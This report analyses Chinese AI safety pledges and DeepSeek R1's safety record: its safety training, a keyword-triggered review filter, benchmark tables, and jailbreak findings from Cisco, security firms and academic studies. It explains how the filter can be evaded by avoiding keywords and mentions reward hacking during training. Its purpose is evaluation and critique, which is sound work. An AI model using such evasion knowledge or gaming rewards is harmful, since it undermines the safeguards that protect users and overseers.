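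Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments around the Paris summit, and two did. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported on 7 February 2025 that MiniMax and 01.AI had signed, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. That brought the total to 20. CAICT still counted 20 in September 2025, so DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had apparently not signed. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called compliance with the commitments patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

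### What the companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT asked signatories of the Chinese pledges to send details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying them out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluation. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents tie safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities are, so CAICT was asking for more than the commitments require.

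The results appeared in July on a website run by CAICT and AIIA. According to CAICT, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices across the six commitments, including team structures, risk management plans, safety baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. Since 22 companies had signed up, about four did not contribute.

Concordia AI, however, describes the 43 entries as brief summaries of common practices and calls them relatively generic, with little insight into what any single company does. For instance, a reader can't judge DeepSeek's red-teaming from a statement like "We conduct red-teaming" without also knowing which version it tested, how many requests and what attacks it used, and how often the attacks worked.

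CAICT's report covers Alibaba only briefly. According to the report, Alibaba has set up an internal organisation for AI safety governance, manages risk across the whole life of a product, and has defined compliance points for personal information, content safety, model safety and intellectual property. These measures correspond to the commitments on organisation and data, and are close to what the binding Chinese rules cover. The description does not mention thresholds for severe misuse or a procedure for holding back a dangerous model. CAICT thanks Alibaba, among other organisations, for helping with the report, so this is a friendly description and should not be taken for an audit.

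The report credits DeepSeek with no safety practices, while China Mobile, Tencent and iFlytek each get credit for specific work, such as a set of internal risk guidelines or an audit of the code around a model. It mentions DeepSeek only as a model that other people install, in the Ollama example and in a China Mobile project that uses large models to help run network security. DeepSeek may have submitted a thorough account of its safety work to CAICT, but the report does not name the 18 companies and shows no sign of such an account.

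The disclosures also had not yet been checked systematically. CAICT writes that future testing could help ensure that they are true and effective. It could use the AI Safety Benchmark it has already built with more than 30 organisations, which combines over a million test items with more than 20 attack methods. Matching each company's disclosure with its benchmark result would have made the exercise far more informative, but the report gives no such results for named companies.

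### Was there a second round that DeepSeek did not sign?

The follow-up also produced a dispute about DeepSeek. On 26 July 2025, at the Shanghai conference, CAICT and several partners presented an expanded text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework. In the online magazine AI Frontiers, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that some key players, "notably including DeepSeek", were conspicuously absent from this second round of commitments. If true, this would suggest that DeepSeek made safety commitments as a little-known start-up and backed away from them once it was famous.

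A reader called the article highly misleading in a comment beneath it. The reader said the supposed second round was AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the original commitments.

CAICT's notice, which the security news site Secrss reprinted with the full text in Chinese and English, does not fully support either side. The Framework is a set of seven commitments meant to serve as a code of conduct, not a work plan. Most of the commitments repeat the 2024 text almost word for word. Future work is mentioned only in the covering notice, where CAICT says it will work with the signatory companies on disclosure, testing and verification.

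The text CAICT published describes the Framework as an initiative by members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It comes with no list of companies, so in that form it isn't a second round of company signatures. The article does not identify the list that omitted DeepSeek. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers of July 2025 as joining the original 17, which does not suggest that DeepSeek had withdrawn.

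CAICT most likely updated the text without asking the companies to sign again. If so, DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence that it refused, but there is no basis for crediting DeepSeek or Alibaba with the promises added in 2025. The reader's other claim, that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, is plausible but can't be confirmed from CAICT's report, which doesn't name the 18 companies.

The new promises are modest. One concerns international cooperation. The research commitment now covers the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and "in high-risk scenarios", which could include cyberattacks and biological weapons, although the text names neither. In the same revision, the drafters dropped the references to agents, embodied AI and uncontrollable elements, and they still included no thresholds or promise to withhold a model.

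### How two outside indexes scored the companies

Two international indexes offer a check that does not depend on CAICT. Neither covers Moonshot.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator on which a company discloses the information. The indicators cover how a model is made, including its data and computing power, as well as its abilities, risks and safeguards, and its use after release. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gathers evidence on a few dozen indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and safety frameworks. A panel of experts then uses the evidence to assign grades, with an A worth 4 points.

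| Developer | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D (1.02) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.98) |

DeepSeek scored within three points of OpenAI on transparency, much closer than its reputation would suggest. The average was only about 40, so the small gap reflects OpenAI's low score as much as DeepSeek's performance. IBM scored 95, so a commercial developer can meet nearly all of the indicators. Publishing weights evidently does not make a company transparent in this sense, because anyone can download a model without learning what data it was trained on or how its developer tested it.

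The safety grades, for which reviewers weigh what a company has done about severe risks, differ far more. Both Chinese developers score more than a full grade point below OpenAI. DeepSeek had risen from an F (0.37 points) in July 2025. Its *Nature* paper came out between the two editions and may have helped, but the institute had also revised its indicators, so the rise is weak evidence that DeepSeek's practice changed.

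Individual items show what kind of gap the scores reflect:

- **Environmental impact.** In the transparency index, DeepSeek and Alibaba earned nothing for disclosing energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Neither did OpenAI or Anthropic. These points have no connection with misuse.
- **Seoul commitments.** The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), one of the evidence sheets behind the safety grades, records whether a company signed at Seoul and put a safety framework into practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all signed and published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and the AIIA commitments do not ask for such a framework.
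- **Survey.** For the July 2025 edition the institute sent each company a questionnaire. As the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows, DeepSeek did not answer, and neither did Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Zhipu did, so a Chinese developer could take part if it chose to.
- **Superintelligence statement.** The Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists no signatory from DeepSeek or Alibaba, while Zhipu's chief executive had signed. This measures a political position, and one that the institute itself promotes.

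The item on Seoul deserves the most weight, because it concerns what a company will do when a model proves dangerous. Even for this item, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because where the institute describes a framework as substantially implemented, it relies on the company's own survey response, much as CAICT relied on what its signatories sent in. Both indexes also depend heavily on public evidence. A Chinese developer that submits a long safety assessment to its regulator, as the filing rules require, gets little credit unless it also publishes the results.

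## DeepSeek's safety disclosures in Nature

DeepSeek's fullest public account of its safety work is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The paper's supplement includes a safety report of about eleven pages, with results for R1 with and without the filter on DeepSeek's hosted service. DeepSeek had already released R1's weights, and it acknowledges in the report that the model is "relatively unsafe" without the filter.

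### What changed between the preprint and the paper

DeepSeek first described R1 in a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which it posted in January 2025 and revised a year later. The first version is almost entirely about reasoning. In it, DeepSeek wrote little about safety except that a second round of reinforcement learning aimed to make R1 harmless as well as helpful, and that it judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the written-out reasoning. It gave no safety data, safety scores or description of the hosted filter.

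The only effect of safety training that DeepSeek measured in that version was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. R1 did worse than V3, and DeepSeek attributed this mainly to R1 refusing some of the questions after safety training. DeepSeek said R1 would have scored above 70% without that training. In the revised preprint, R1 scored 63.7% and V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused.

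Peer review explains at least part of the difference between the two versions. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek toned down descriptions that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, in response to reviewers. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, told the magazine that it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if companies don't share most of the process publicly. Outsiders had also been criticising R1's safety since its release, which may have given DeepSeek another reason to add the material.

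Most of the tests seem to date from after R1's release. DeepSeek took some of its figures from a public leaderboard in April 2025, three months after it published the weights, and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February. DeepSeek may have run other tests before January, but this comparison can't be the pre-release red-teaming it had promised in December 2024. By the time the paper appeared, DeepSeek had released R1-0528 and V3.1, so the results cover a model it had already replaced in its own service, though the original weights remain publicly available.

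tech360.tv quotes Fang Liang as saying that the recognition might encourage other Chinese companies to disclose more about safety, as long as they want to publish in leading journals. That condition matters, because DeepSeek released V3.2 without a journal paper, and its system card mentioned no safety evaluations.

### Where safety enters R1's training

R1 and V3 start from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and R1 then goes through four stages of post-training. DeepSeek first fine-tunes the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then applies reinforcement learning to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. In the third stage, it uses supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 of these involve reasoning, and 200,000 cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek reused part of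 V3's training examples for the non-reasoning group. Some of the reused examples may be refusals, but DeepSeek gives no count.

Safety has a defined role only in the fourth stage, another round of reinforcement learning. For that stage, Guo and colleagues trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under a set of guidelines. The safety model scores each answer separately, whereas they trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to pick the better of the two. Separate scoring suits safety because both answers in a pair can be dangerous, and a comparison would still reward the less dangerous one.

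DeepSeek doesn't disclose the guidelines, who applied the labels, the share of unsafe answers or the reward model's error rate. It also contradicts its description of this model as trained on single labelled answers when it writes, in the *Nature* supplement's section on training data, that both reward models learned from ranked responses.

The total reward in the fourth stage is a sum:

Reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

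The reasoning reward applies to problems with a checkable answer. The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the right language. The general reward combines a format score with a score from one of the two reward models. DeepSeek assigns every general question to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, which determines which model scores the answer. If the request for a phishing page from the earlier examples is in the safety set, the safety model scores the answer instead of the helpfulness model, so a curt refusal can score as high as a careful explanation of how to recognise fake login pages.

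The comparison with the group's average, described earlier, uses 16 answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose, as an invented example that ignores the format and language rewards, that 12 of 16 answers to the phishing request are safe and score 1, while four contain a working page and score 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each safe answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsafe one about −1.73, so training strongly discourages the phishing page. If all 16 answers are safe, they score the same and the safety reward provides no training signal. The useful training questions are therefore those that still sometimes get a harmful answer, such as disguised requests. DeepSeek doesn't say whether its safety questions included any jailbreaks.

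The safety training was also short. The fourth stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the general questions and the two reward models only in the last 400. It stopped there because longer training against a reward model can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at the task. DeepSeek documents this for the helpfulness reward model, where scores kept rising while results on competitive programming fell. It shows no such problem for the safety reward model, so DeepSeek may have cut R1's safety training short because of a weakness in the helpfulness model.

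If each step used 32 questions, as in the earlier stage, 400 steps would cover 12,800 questions of all kinds. The supplement lists about 12,000 safety questions among roughly 158,000 for reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek sampled questions in that proportion, it trained R1 on about 1,000 safety questions. This is a rough estimate because DeepSeek doesn't give the actual mix, and the number could be several times higher.

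DeepSeek made the six smaller "distilled" models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, and did no reinforcement learning on them. Any tendency to refuse must come from those examples or from the original Qwen or Llama model. Many people who run "DeepSeek R1" on their own computer are running a distilled model, since the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and is too large for most personal computers. The safety report has no results for the distilled models.

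### How the risk control system works

The risk control system works in two steps after each exchange.

1. A program compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it flags the exchange as potentially unsafe.
2. The system puts the flagged message and R1's answer into a fixed review prompt and sends it to DeepSeek-V3. V3 writes a short risk analysis and lists the numbers of any safety standards that the answer breaks, or −1 if it breaks none. The system uses this result to decide whether to retract the exchange.

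The *Nature* supplement prints the whole review prompt, which has eleven standards. One covers advice on illegal activity, including weapons, drugs, controlled biochemicals, hacking and online fraud. Others cover discrimination, self-harm, invented bank details, risky investment tips and promises that a chatbot can't keep. The prompt also requires answers to follow "local policies". It forbids predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes within the next six months, and instructions for getting around network restrictions. The standards mix misuse prevention, consumer protection and Chinese content rules, much like the national standard for the government filing.

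If a user asks for the phishing page in plain words, a term such as "password" might trigger the first step. V3 then reads the finished page and should cite the standard on illegal activity. The story about a fraud course for bank staff is less likely to work on V3 than on R1, because the review prompt includes a warning that users may use role-play or leading questions, and an instruction to treat unsafe content as a violation even when it comes with a disclaimer. V3's task is also easier because it can judge the page R1 has written, while R1 has to predict from the request where the conversation is heading.

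The keyword list is the weak point because the first step checks only what the user wrote. If a request contains no listed term, V3 never reviews the answer, however harmful it is. DeepSeek describes the list as comprehensive but doesn't publish it. The company also doesn't say whether its "official services" include the API as well as the app.

### The public benchmarks

DeepSeek reports results on six public safety benchmarks. Simple Safety Tests consists of blunt requests about topics like illegal items, scams and self-harm. BBQ tests for social bias, and Anthropic Red Team uses attacks that people wrote against an earlier model. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound harmful, and Do-Not-Answer covers 61 types of risk. DeepSeek ran Do-Not-Answer and the sixth benchmark, HarmBench, itself and took the other scores from HELM, an independent evaluation platform.

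In the table, higher is safer. "Reasoning hidden" appears to mean that the score covers only R1's final answer.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 72.7 | 92.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.0 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| R1 with filter | 89.3 | 95.0 |
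| R1 without filter | 35.0 | 85.9 |
| R1 with filter, reasoning hidden | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| R1 without filter, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 89.7 |

With the filter, R1's average is higher than those of o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it ranks last without the filter. Even that lower average, 85.9, may be too high. Only HarmBench has a separate score without the filter, and DeepSeek uses the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages. It doesn't say whether all five came from R1 without the filter.

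The gap between 35.0 and 58.0 also matters to people who download the weights, because they can read all of R1's reasoning, which often contained material that its final answer left out. The lower score is therefore the better guide to what they can get from the model.

DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to questions about intellectual property. In its example, R1 fails the test because it doesn't refuse a request for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World". DeepSeek has a point, since reciting a song is not dangerous in the way that writing malware is, and both failures count the same in a single score.

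Copyright can't explain most of the result, though. HarmBench's full set has 400 text requests, 100 of them about copyright, so a score of 35% would mean 260 failures. Even if R1 had failed every copyright request, it would also have failed at least 160 of the other 300, or 53%. DeepSeek doesn't say how many requests it used. Its percentages would also fit a set of 300, and if 100 of those were about copyright, R1 would still have failed at least 95 of the other 200. Copyright could explain more of the result for the final answers alone, where the same calculation on the full set gives at least 68 failures on the 300 other requests, or 23%.

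The filter raised R1's score to 89.3%, although none of the eleven standards mentions copyright. Either V3 blocked the lyrics under the general rule about local law, or many of R1's failures without the filter were not about lyrics.

DeepSeek also replaced HarmBench's usual judge, a small Llama model that it found unreliable, with GPT-4o. This may well have made the grading more accurate, but it means these scores are not directly comparable with other testers' HarmBench results.

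### The in-house test and the jailbreaks

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It sorts harm into 28 subcategories, with 20 questions for each in Chinese and the same 20 in English, which makes 1,120. GPT-4o gives each answer one of three labels:

- **Unsafe** means that the answer breaks safety or ethical standards.
- **Safe** means that the model gives a relevant answer, points out the risk and adds suitable cautions.
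- **Rejection** means that the model refuses without engaging with the question, or that the filter blocks the exchange.

DeepSeek treats a rejection as between safe and unsafe because it gives the user no warning or useful information. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o agreed with human graders on more than 95% of a sample.

For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek collected 2,232 attack templates and attached them at random to the same questions. The figures in the table are percentages of all answers, and the remainder in each case were safe.

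| Model | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
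| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gives unsafe answers to about one in four plain questions, the highest rate of any model in the table, though GPT-4o's is only slightly lower. DeepSeek calls only these two models "relatively unsafe". The filter cuts R1's rate to 8.5%, slightly below o1's.

DeepSeek also claims that R1 performs "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. That is true only with the filter on, when 6.6% of its answers in this category are unsafe. Without the filter, 28.9% are unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested. The claim would have badly misled anyone who relied on it when downloading R1.

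Without the filter, jailbreaks raise R1's unsafe rate from 25.2% to 85.9%, while no other model in the table exceeds 36.4%. R1 also rejects fewer requests with a jailbreak than without one.

V3 is the most informative comparison because it has the same base model as R1, and its unsafe rate under the same attacks was 36.4%. The difference must come largely from DeepSeek's post-training. One plausible explanation is that R1's long training on reasoning problems rewarded it for working through whatever it was asked, and its brief safety training included too few disguised requests to counteract this. The grading may also have contributed. DeepSeek doesn't say whether GPT-4o saw R1's reasoning in this test, and on HarmBench, showing the reasoning lowered R1's score by 23 points.

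With the filter on, R1 gives fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks (4.3%) than to plain questions (8.5%). The most likely reason is that a jailbreak template adds a lot of text, some of it suspicious, which gives the keyword list more to match. An attacker who knows about the list could avoid such wording. DeepSeek used a fixed collection of templates and doesn't report any attacks designed against its own filter, so a determined attacker may get unsafe answers more than 4.3% of the time.

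The filter also blocks some safe answers. On the plain questions, it reduced R1's unsafe answers by 16.7 percentage points but increased rejections by 21.7, so the share of safe answers fell by five points. V3's share fell by the same amount. Every question in this set touches on a risk, so the results don't measure how often the filter interrupts an ordinary conversation that contains a keyword.

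Outside testers had published jailbreak results for R1 soon after its release. Fortune (2025) reported a result of 26% for o1-preview in one such test; DeepSeek's own test gave 12.1% for the later o1. The models, questions and attacks all differed, so neither figure shows that the other is wrong.

### How one set of answers gets two scores

DeepSeek counts the filter's refusals as safe answers in the public benchmarks. In its in-house test, it classes them as rejections, separate from safe and unsafe answers. In a test covering 50 languages, it gives each refusal most of the available points.

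For that test, DeepSeek translated its in-house questions into other languages, using only a sample of them for the less common ones, for a total of 9,330 questions. A safe answer earns five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3% of the available points. With the filter on, V3 and R1 scored close to that, at 86.5% and 85.9%. Without it, they fell to 75.3% and 74.2%, about level with GPT-4o at 75.2%. A program that refused every question would score 80% under these rules, higher than GPT-4o and both unfiltered DeepSeek models.

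DeepSeek also calls a language "high-risk" for a model that scores below 60% in it. It found no high-risk languages for R1, two for GPT-4o (Tibetan and Amharic), and one for V3 without the filter (Somali). R1's protection thus seems modest but fairly even across languages.

An example with invented numbers can separate the effects of the filter and the scoring rule. Suppose R1 receives 100 harmful requests, answers 60 safely, refuses 10 and gives unsafe answers to 30. On the hosted service, the filter then blocks 25 of the unsafe answers and, by mistake, five of the safe ones.

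| | Downloaded weights | Hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 60 | 55 |
| Refusals and blocked answers | 10 | 40 |
| Unsafe answers | 30 | 5 |
| Score if refusals count as safe | 70% | 95% |
| Score under the 50-language rules | 68% | 87% |

Both columns cover the same 100 R1 answers. Someone who reads "95% safe" and installs the weights will get six times as many unsafe answers as the hosted service lets through.

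It is reasonable to count a blocked answer as safe, because a user of the hosted service who asks for a phishing page and gets a refusal doesn't have the page, whether the model or the filter stopped it. DeepSeek also points out that other companies' scores include whatever filters those companies use, so the fair comparison with o1 or Claude is R1 with its filter. But people can download R1 and run it without the filter, which they can't do with o1 or Claude, so the hosted score applies to only some of R1's users.

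In the ethics statement of the revised preprint, DeepSeek says that R1's "inherent" safety is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's, and that the risk control system raises it to a superior standard. The comparison with GPT-4o holds for plain questions and for the tests in 50 languages. But without the risk control system, R1 scores 35.0 on HarmBench against GPT-4o's 72.7, and its unsafe rate under jailbreaks is nearly three times as high.

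### What DeepSeek did not test

In the same ethics statement, DeepSeek warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning makes such plans more practical to carry out. The safety report doesn't test this claim about frontier risk. DeepSeek's graders checked whether an answer broke a rule but didn't measure whether it would help anyone succeed, so a vague paragraph about explosives and a workable set of instructions each count as one unsafe answer.

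The report also has no test of how much R1 would help a beginner make a biological or chemical weapon, or how well it could carry out a cyberattack. Cybercrime is one of the 28 subcategories and accounts for 40 of the 1,120 questions, while family, marriage, academic and professional ethics together account for 160. DeepSeek reports no tests of agent hijacking, or of whether R1 would deceive its users or resist control.

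DeepSeek acknowledges that fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections, but it also doesn't report how many examples or how much computing power this would take. That is arguably the most useful thing a safety report could measure for a model under an MIT licence. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, lists limited safety evaluations among the paper's overlooked risks and recommends independent auditing. The criticism is fair on frontier risk, although few companies at the time had published a comparison with and without a filter that reflected so poorly on their own model.

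### DeepSeek's advice to people who deploy R1

DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a risk control system like its own, and suggests that they adapt the safety standards in the review prompt to their needs. The advice is sound, since the filter improves the jailbreak results, but it appeared in the *Nature* supplement eight months after DeepSeek released the weights.

Copying DeepSeek's system also takes some work. A developer can reuse the review prompt but has to write a new keyword list, and the published results depend on DeepSeek's list. The developer must also run a second model as the reviewer. DeepSeek uses V3, which is as large as R1, so a small company would probably choose a cheaper model and couldn't assume that it would catch as much. Sending every exchange for review would remove the need for keywords but would require a second model call each time.

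## DeepSeek's 2025 releases under outside tests

Long before DeepSeek published its own safety results in *Nature*, outside testers reported that R1 was easy to misuse. Security companies released the first findings within two weeks of R1's launch in January 2025, and researchers in the United States and China soon followed. In September, a US government body published results from testing three DeepSeek releases on the same tasks. These results are the best available evidence on whether newer versions were harder to misuse.

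### Cisco's 100% result

The best-known figure comes from Cisco researchers working with the University of Pennsylvania, who drew 50 requests at random from the 400 in HarmBench and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. The search succeeded for all 50 with R1, an attack success rate of 100%. The rate was 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% for GPT-4o and 26% for o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the comparison also included Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

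Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if the program found any jailbreak that worked. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for the unfiltered R1 is compatible with Cisco's result, since a program that keeps searching should succeed more often than a template picked at random.

Cisco's test used only 50 requests, so each is worth two percentage points. R1 resisted none, Llama (an American open-weight model) resisted two, and GPT-4o resisted seven. A model with a true failure rate of 96% would still fail all 50 in about 13% of such tests (0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.13), so Cisco's result can't establish that R1 was weaker than Llama. The gap between R1 and o1-preview, which resisted 37 requests, is far too large to be chance.

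Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". ITPro points out that no direct evidence links those methods to the result. A reader commenting on Cisco's post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little or no emphasis on safety in the first place. DeepSeek later reported that it used the safety reward model only for the last 400 steps of R1's training, which fits the reader's explanation at least as well as Cisco's. Cisco's six models did not include V3, which has the same base model as R1 but much less reasoning training. Cisco could have tested its theory by attacking V3 too.

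Cisco said the whole assessment cost less than $50, which suggests an attacker would need to spend little. Cisco also had a commercial interest in the findings. It described its method as similar to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product, and concluded that businesses should use third-party guardrails.

### The other security companies

Palo Alto Networks, another security company, reported in the same week that it had fairly easily got DeepSeek's model to give tips on stealing data and sending phishing emails. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) covered that report and also the cloud security company Wiz's discovery of an exposed DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys. The exposed database was a failure to protect users' data and does not affect what R1 will write.

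Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security and compliance software, tested a wider range of harms. Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* reports that 45% of Enkrypt's harmful-content prompts got past R1's protections and 83% of its bias tests produced discriminatory output. Enkrypt also found that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output. If that comparison refers to the same prompts as the 45% figure, o1's rate was about 4%.

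In its headline results, Enkrypt compared R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, o1 on insecure code and GPT-4o on toxic language, so its multiples can't be used to rank the models. It also said that R1 was three and a half times more likely than o1 or Claude 3 Opus to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content. This was the closest any of the early tests came to testing frontier risk, but a count of such content doesn't show whether it would help someone make a weapon. Enkrypt's chief executive recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, which are similar to what the company sells.

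AppSOC, which also sells AI security software, reported that R1 had failure rates of 91% for jailbreaks, 93% for malware and 68% for toxicity, according to HotHardware's *DeepSeek Test Exposes A Nightmare Of Security And Harmful Content Flaws*. Enkrypt, however, found profanity, hate speech or extremist narratives in 6.68% of all responses. The tenfold difference probably comes from what each company asked and counted. HotHardware averaged AppSOC's six categories to get an overall rate of 81.8%, but this average has little meaning because it gives factual errors the same weight as malware.

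All of these companies gain if businesses worry about R1, and their published summaries include little detail about the requests behind the percentages. Both are reasons to give the exact figures less weight, but the general finding is more reliable because DeepSeek later reached it too.

### Did reasoning training weaken R1?

Two academic studies tested V3 alongside R1, so their results are relevant to Cisco's theory. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used several existing English benchmarks. The largest, AirBench, has 5,694 requests that break government rules or company policies. Other benchmarks contain requests for help with cyberattacks or attempts to misuse a model that can run code, and a set of 810 prompts tests jailbreaks. GPT-4o judged the answers. Two of the co-authors worked at Cisco Research, and a Cisco award paid for part of the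 work.

In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 questions in Chinese and English based on the 31 risks in TC260-003, the Chinese standard for the government filing. They combined some questions with known jailbreaks. Language models and people judged the answers. Some co-authors work at the security company 360.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers. The figures from Ying and colleagues are averages over risk categories.

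| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench, English (Zhou and colleagues) | 61.2 | 48.4 |
| Help with cyberattacks, English (Zhou and colleagues) | 85.4 | 92.6 |
| Misuse of code execution, English (Zhou and colleagues) | 17.8 | 50.4 |
| Plain questions, Chinese (Ying and colleagues) | 9.3 | 22.5 |
| Plain questions, English (Ying and colleagues) | 12.9 | 62.2 |
| Jailbreaks, English (Zhou and colleagues) | 84.6 | 73.9 |
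| Jailbreaks, Chinese (Ying and colleagues) | 99.1 | 87.3 |
| Jailbreaks, English (Ying and colleagues) | 94.0 | 91.1 |

R1 did worse than V3 in four of the five tests without jailbreaks, but better in all three with jailbreaks. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, however, V3 without the filter gave far fewer unsafe answers than R1. Which model looks more vulnerable evidently depends on the attacks used, so DeepSeek's comparison is weak evidence that reasoning training made R1 easier to jailbreak. Cisco's theory has more support from the tests without jailbreaks, but even there the cause could be DeepSeek's light safety training of R1 rather than reasoning training itself.

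Zhou and colleagues suggest that R1 might resist some jailbreaks better because it sometimes identified the danger while reasoning and then gave a fairly safe answer. In other cases it identified the danger but continued anyway, or accepted the attacker's cover story. OpenAI's o3-mini, also a reasoning model, failed on 56.6% of the same jailbreak prompts, a lower rate than R1's but still more than half.

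Ying and colleagues report that the DeepSeek models were on average 21.7 percentage points less safe in English than in Chinese. Nearly all of that gap comes from R1, which was about 40 points worse in English, while V3 was less than four points worse. This conflicts with DeepSeek's own test in 50 languages, in which R1's protection was fairly even. The cause remains unclear, because if DeepSeek had written most of its safety examples in Chinese, V3 should show a similar gap.

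Under the Chinese standard, at least 90% of a model's answers to the test questions must be acceptable. On these questions in Chinese, V3 would just pass and R1 would fail by a wide margin. However, a provider chooses its own test questions for the filing and can rely on its hosted filter. Alibaba's Qwen-Max and a Moonshot model did better on the plain questions, giving unsafe answers to 3.6% and about 6% of them. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, at 26.6%, did slightly worse than R1 in Chinese, so the weakness wasn't unique to DeepSeek.

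Researchers at the state-owned telecoms operator China Unicom tested R1 and V3 in Chinese under the same standard and got a much milder result. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) cites Cisco's 100% as a reason for the study. R1 refused 67.6% of the risky questions and V3 refused 59.8%, but R1 gave no harmful answers and V3 gave them only 0.43% of the time. R1 must therefore have given harmless answers to most of the questions it didn't refuse. It was weakest on discrimination, where it refused only 32%.

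In a separate multiple-choice test, R1 identified risky content correctly 71% of the time, against 84% for V3 and 91% for Alibaba's older Qwen1.5-72B. Zhang and colleagues treat the low refusal rates as a serious weakness, but a refusal rate is a poor measure of danger if the answers do no harm. Their near-zero harm rates and the 22.5% that Ying and colleagues found for R1 in Chinese come from different sets of questions, so they can't both describe R1's safety in general.

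### Harmful reasoning behind safe answers

R1 shows its reasoning to the user, so the user may see harmful content even when the final answer is a refusal. Zhou and colleagues graded the reasoning and the final answer separately, and the reasoning was less safe in all four tests.

| Test | Safe final answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AirBench | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 7.4% | 4.8% |
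| Misuse of code execution | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 33.2% | 18.9% |

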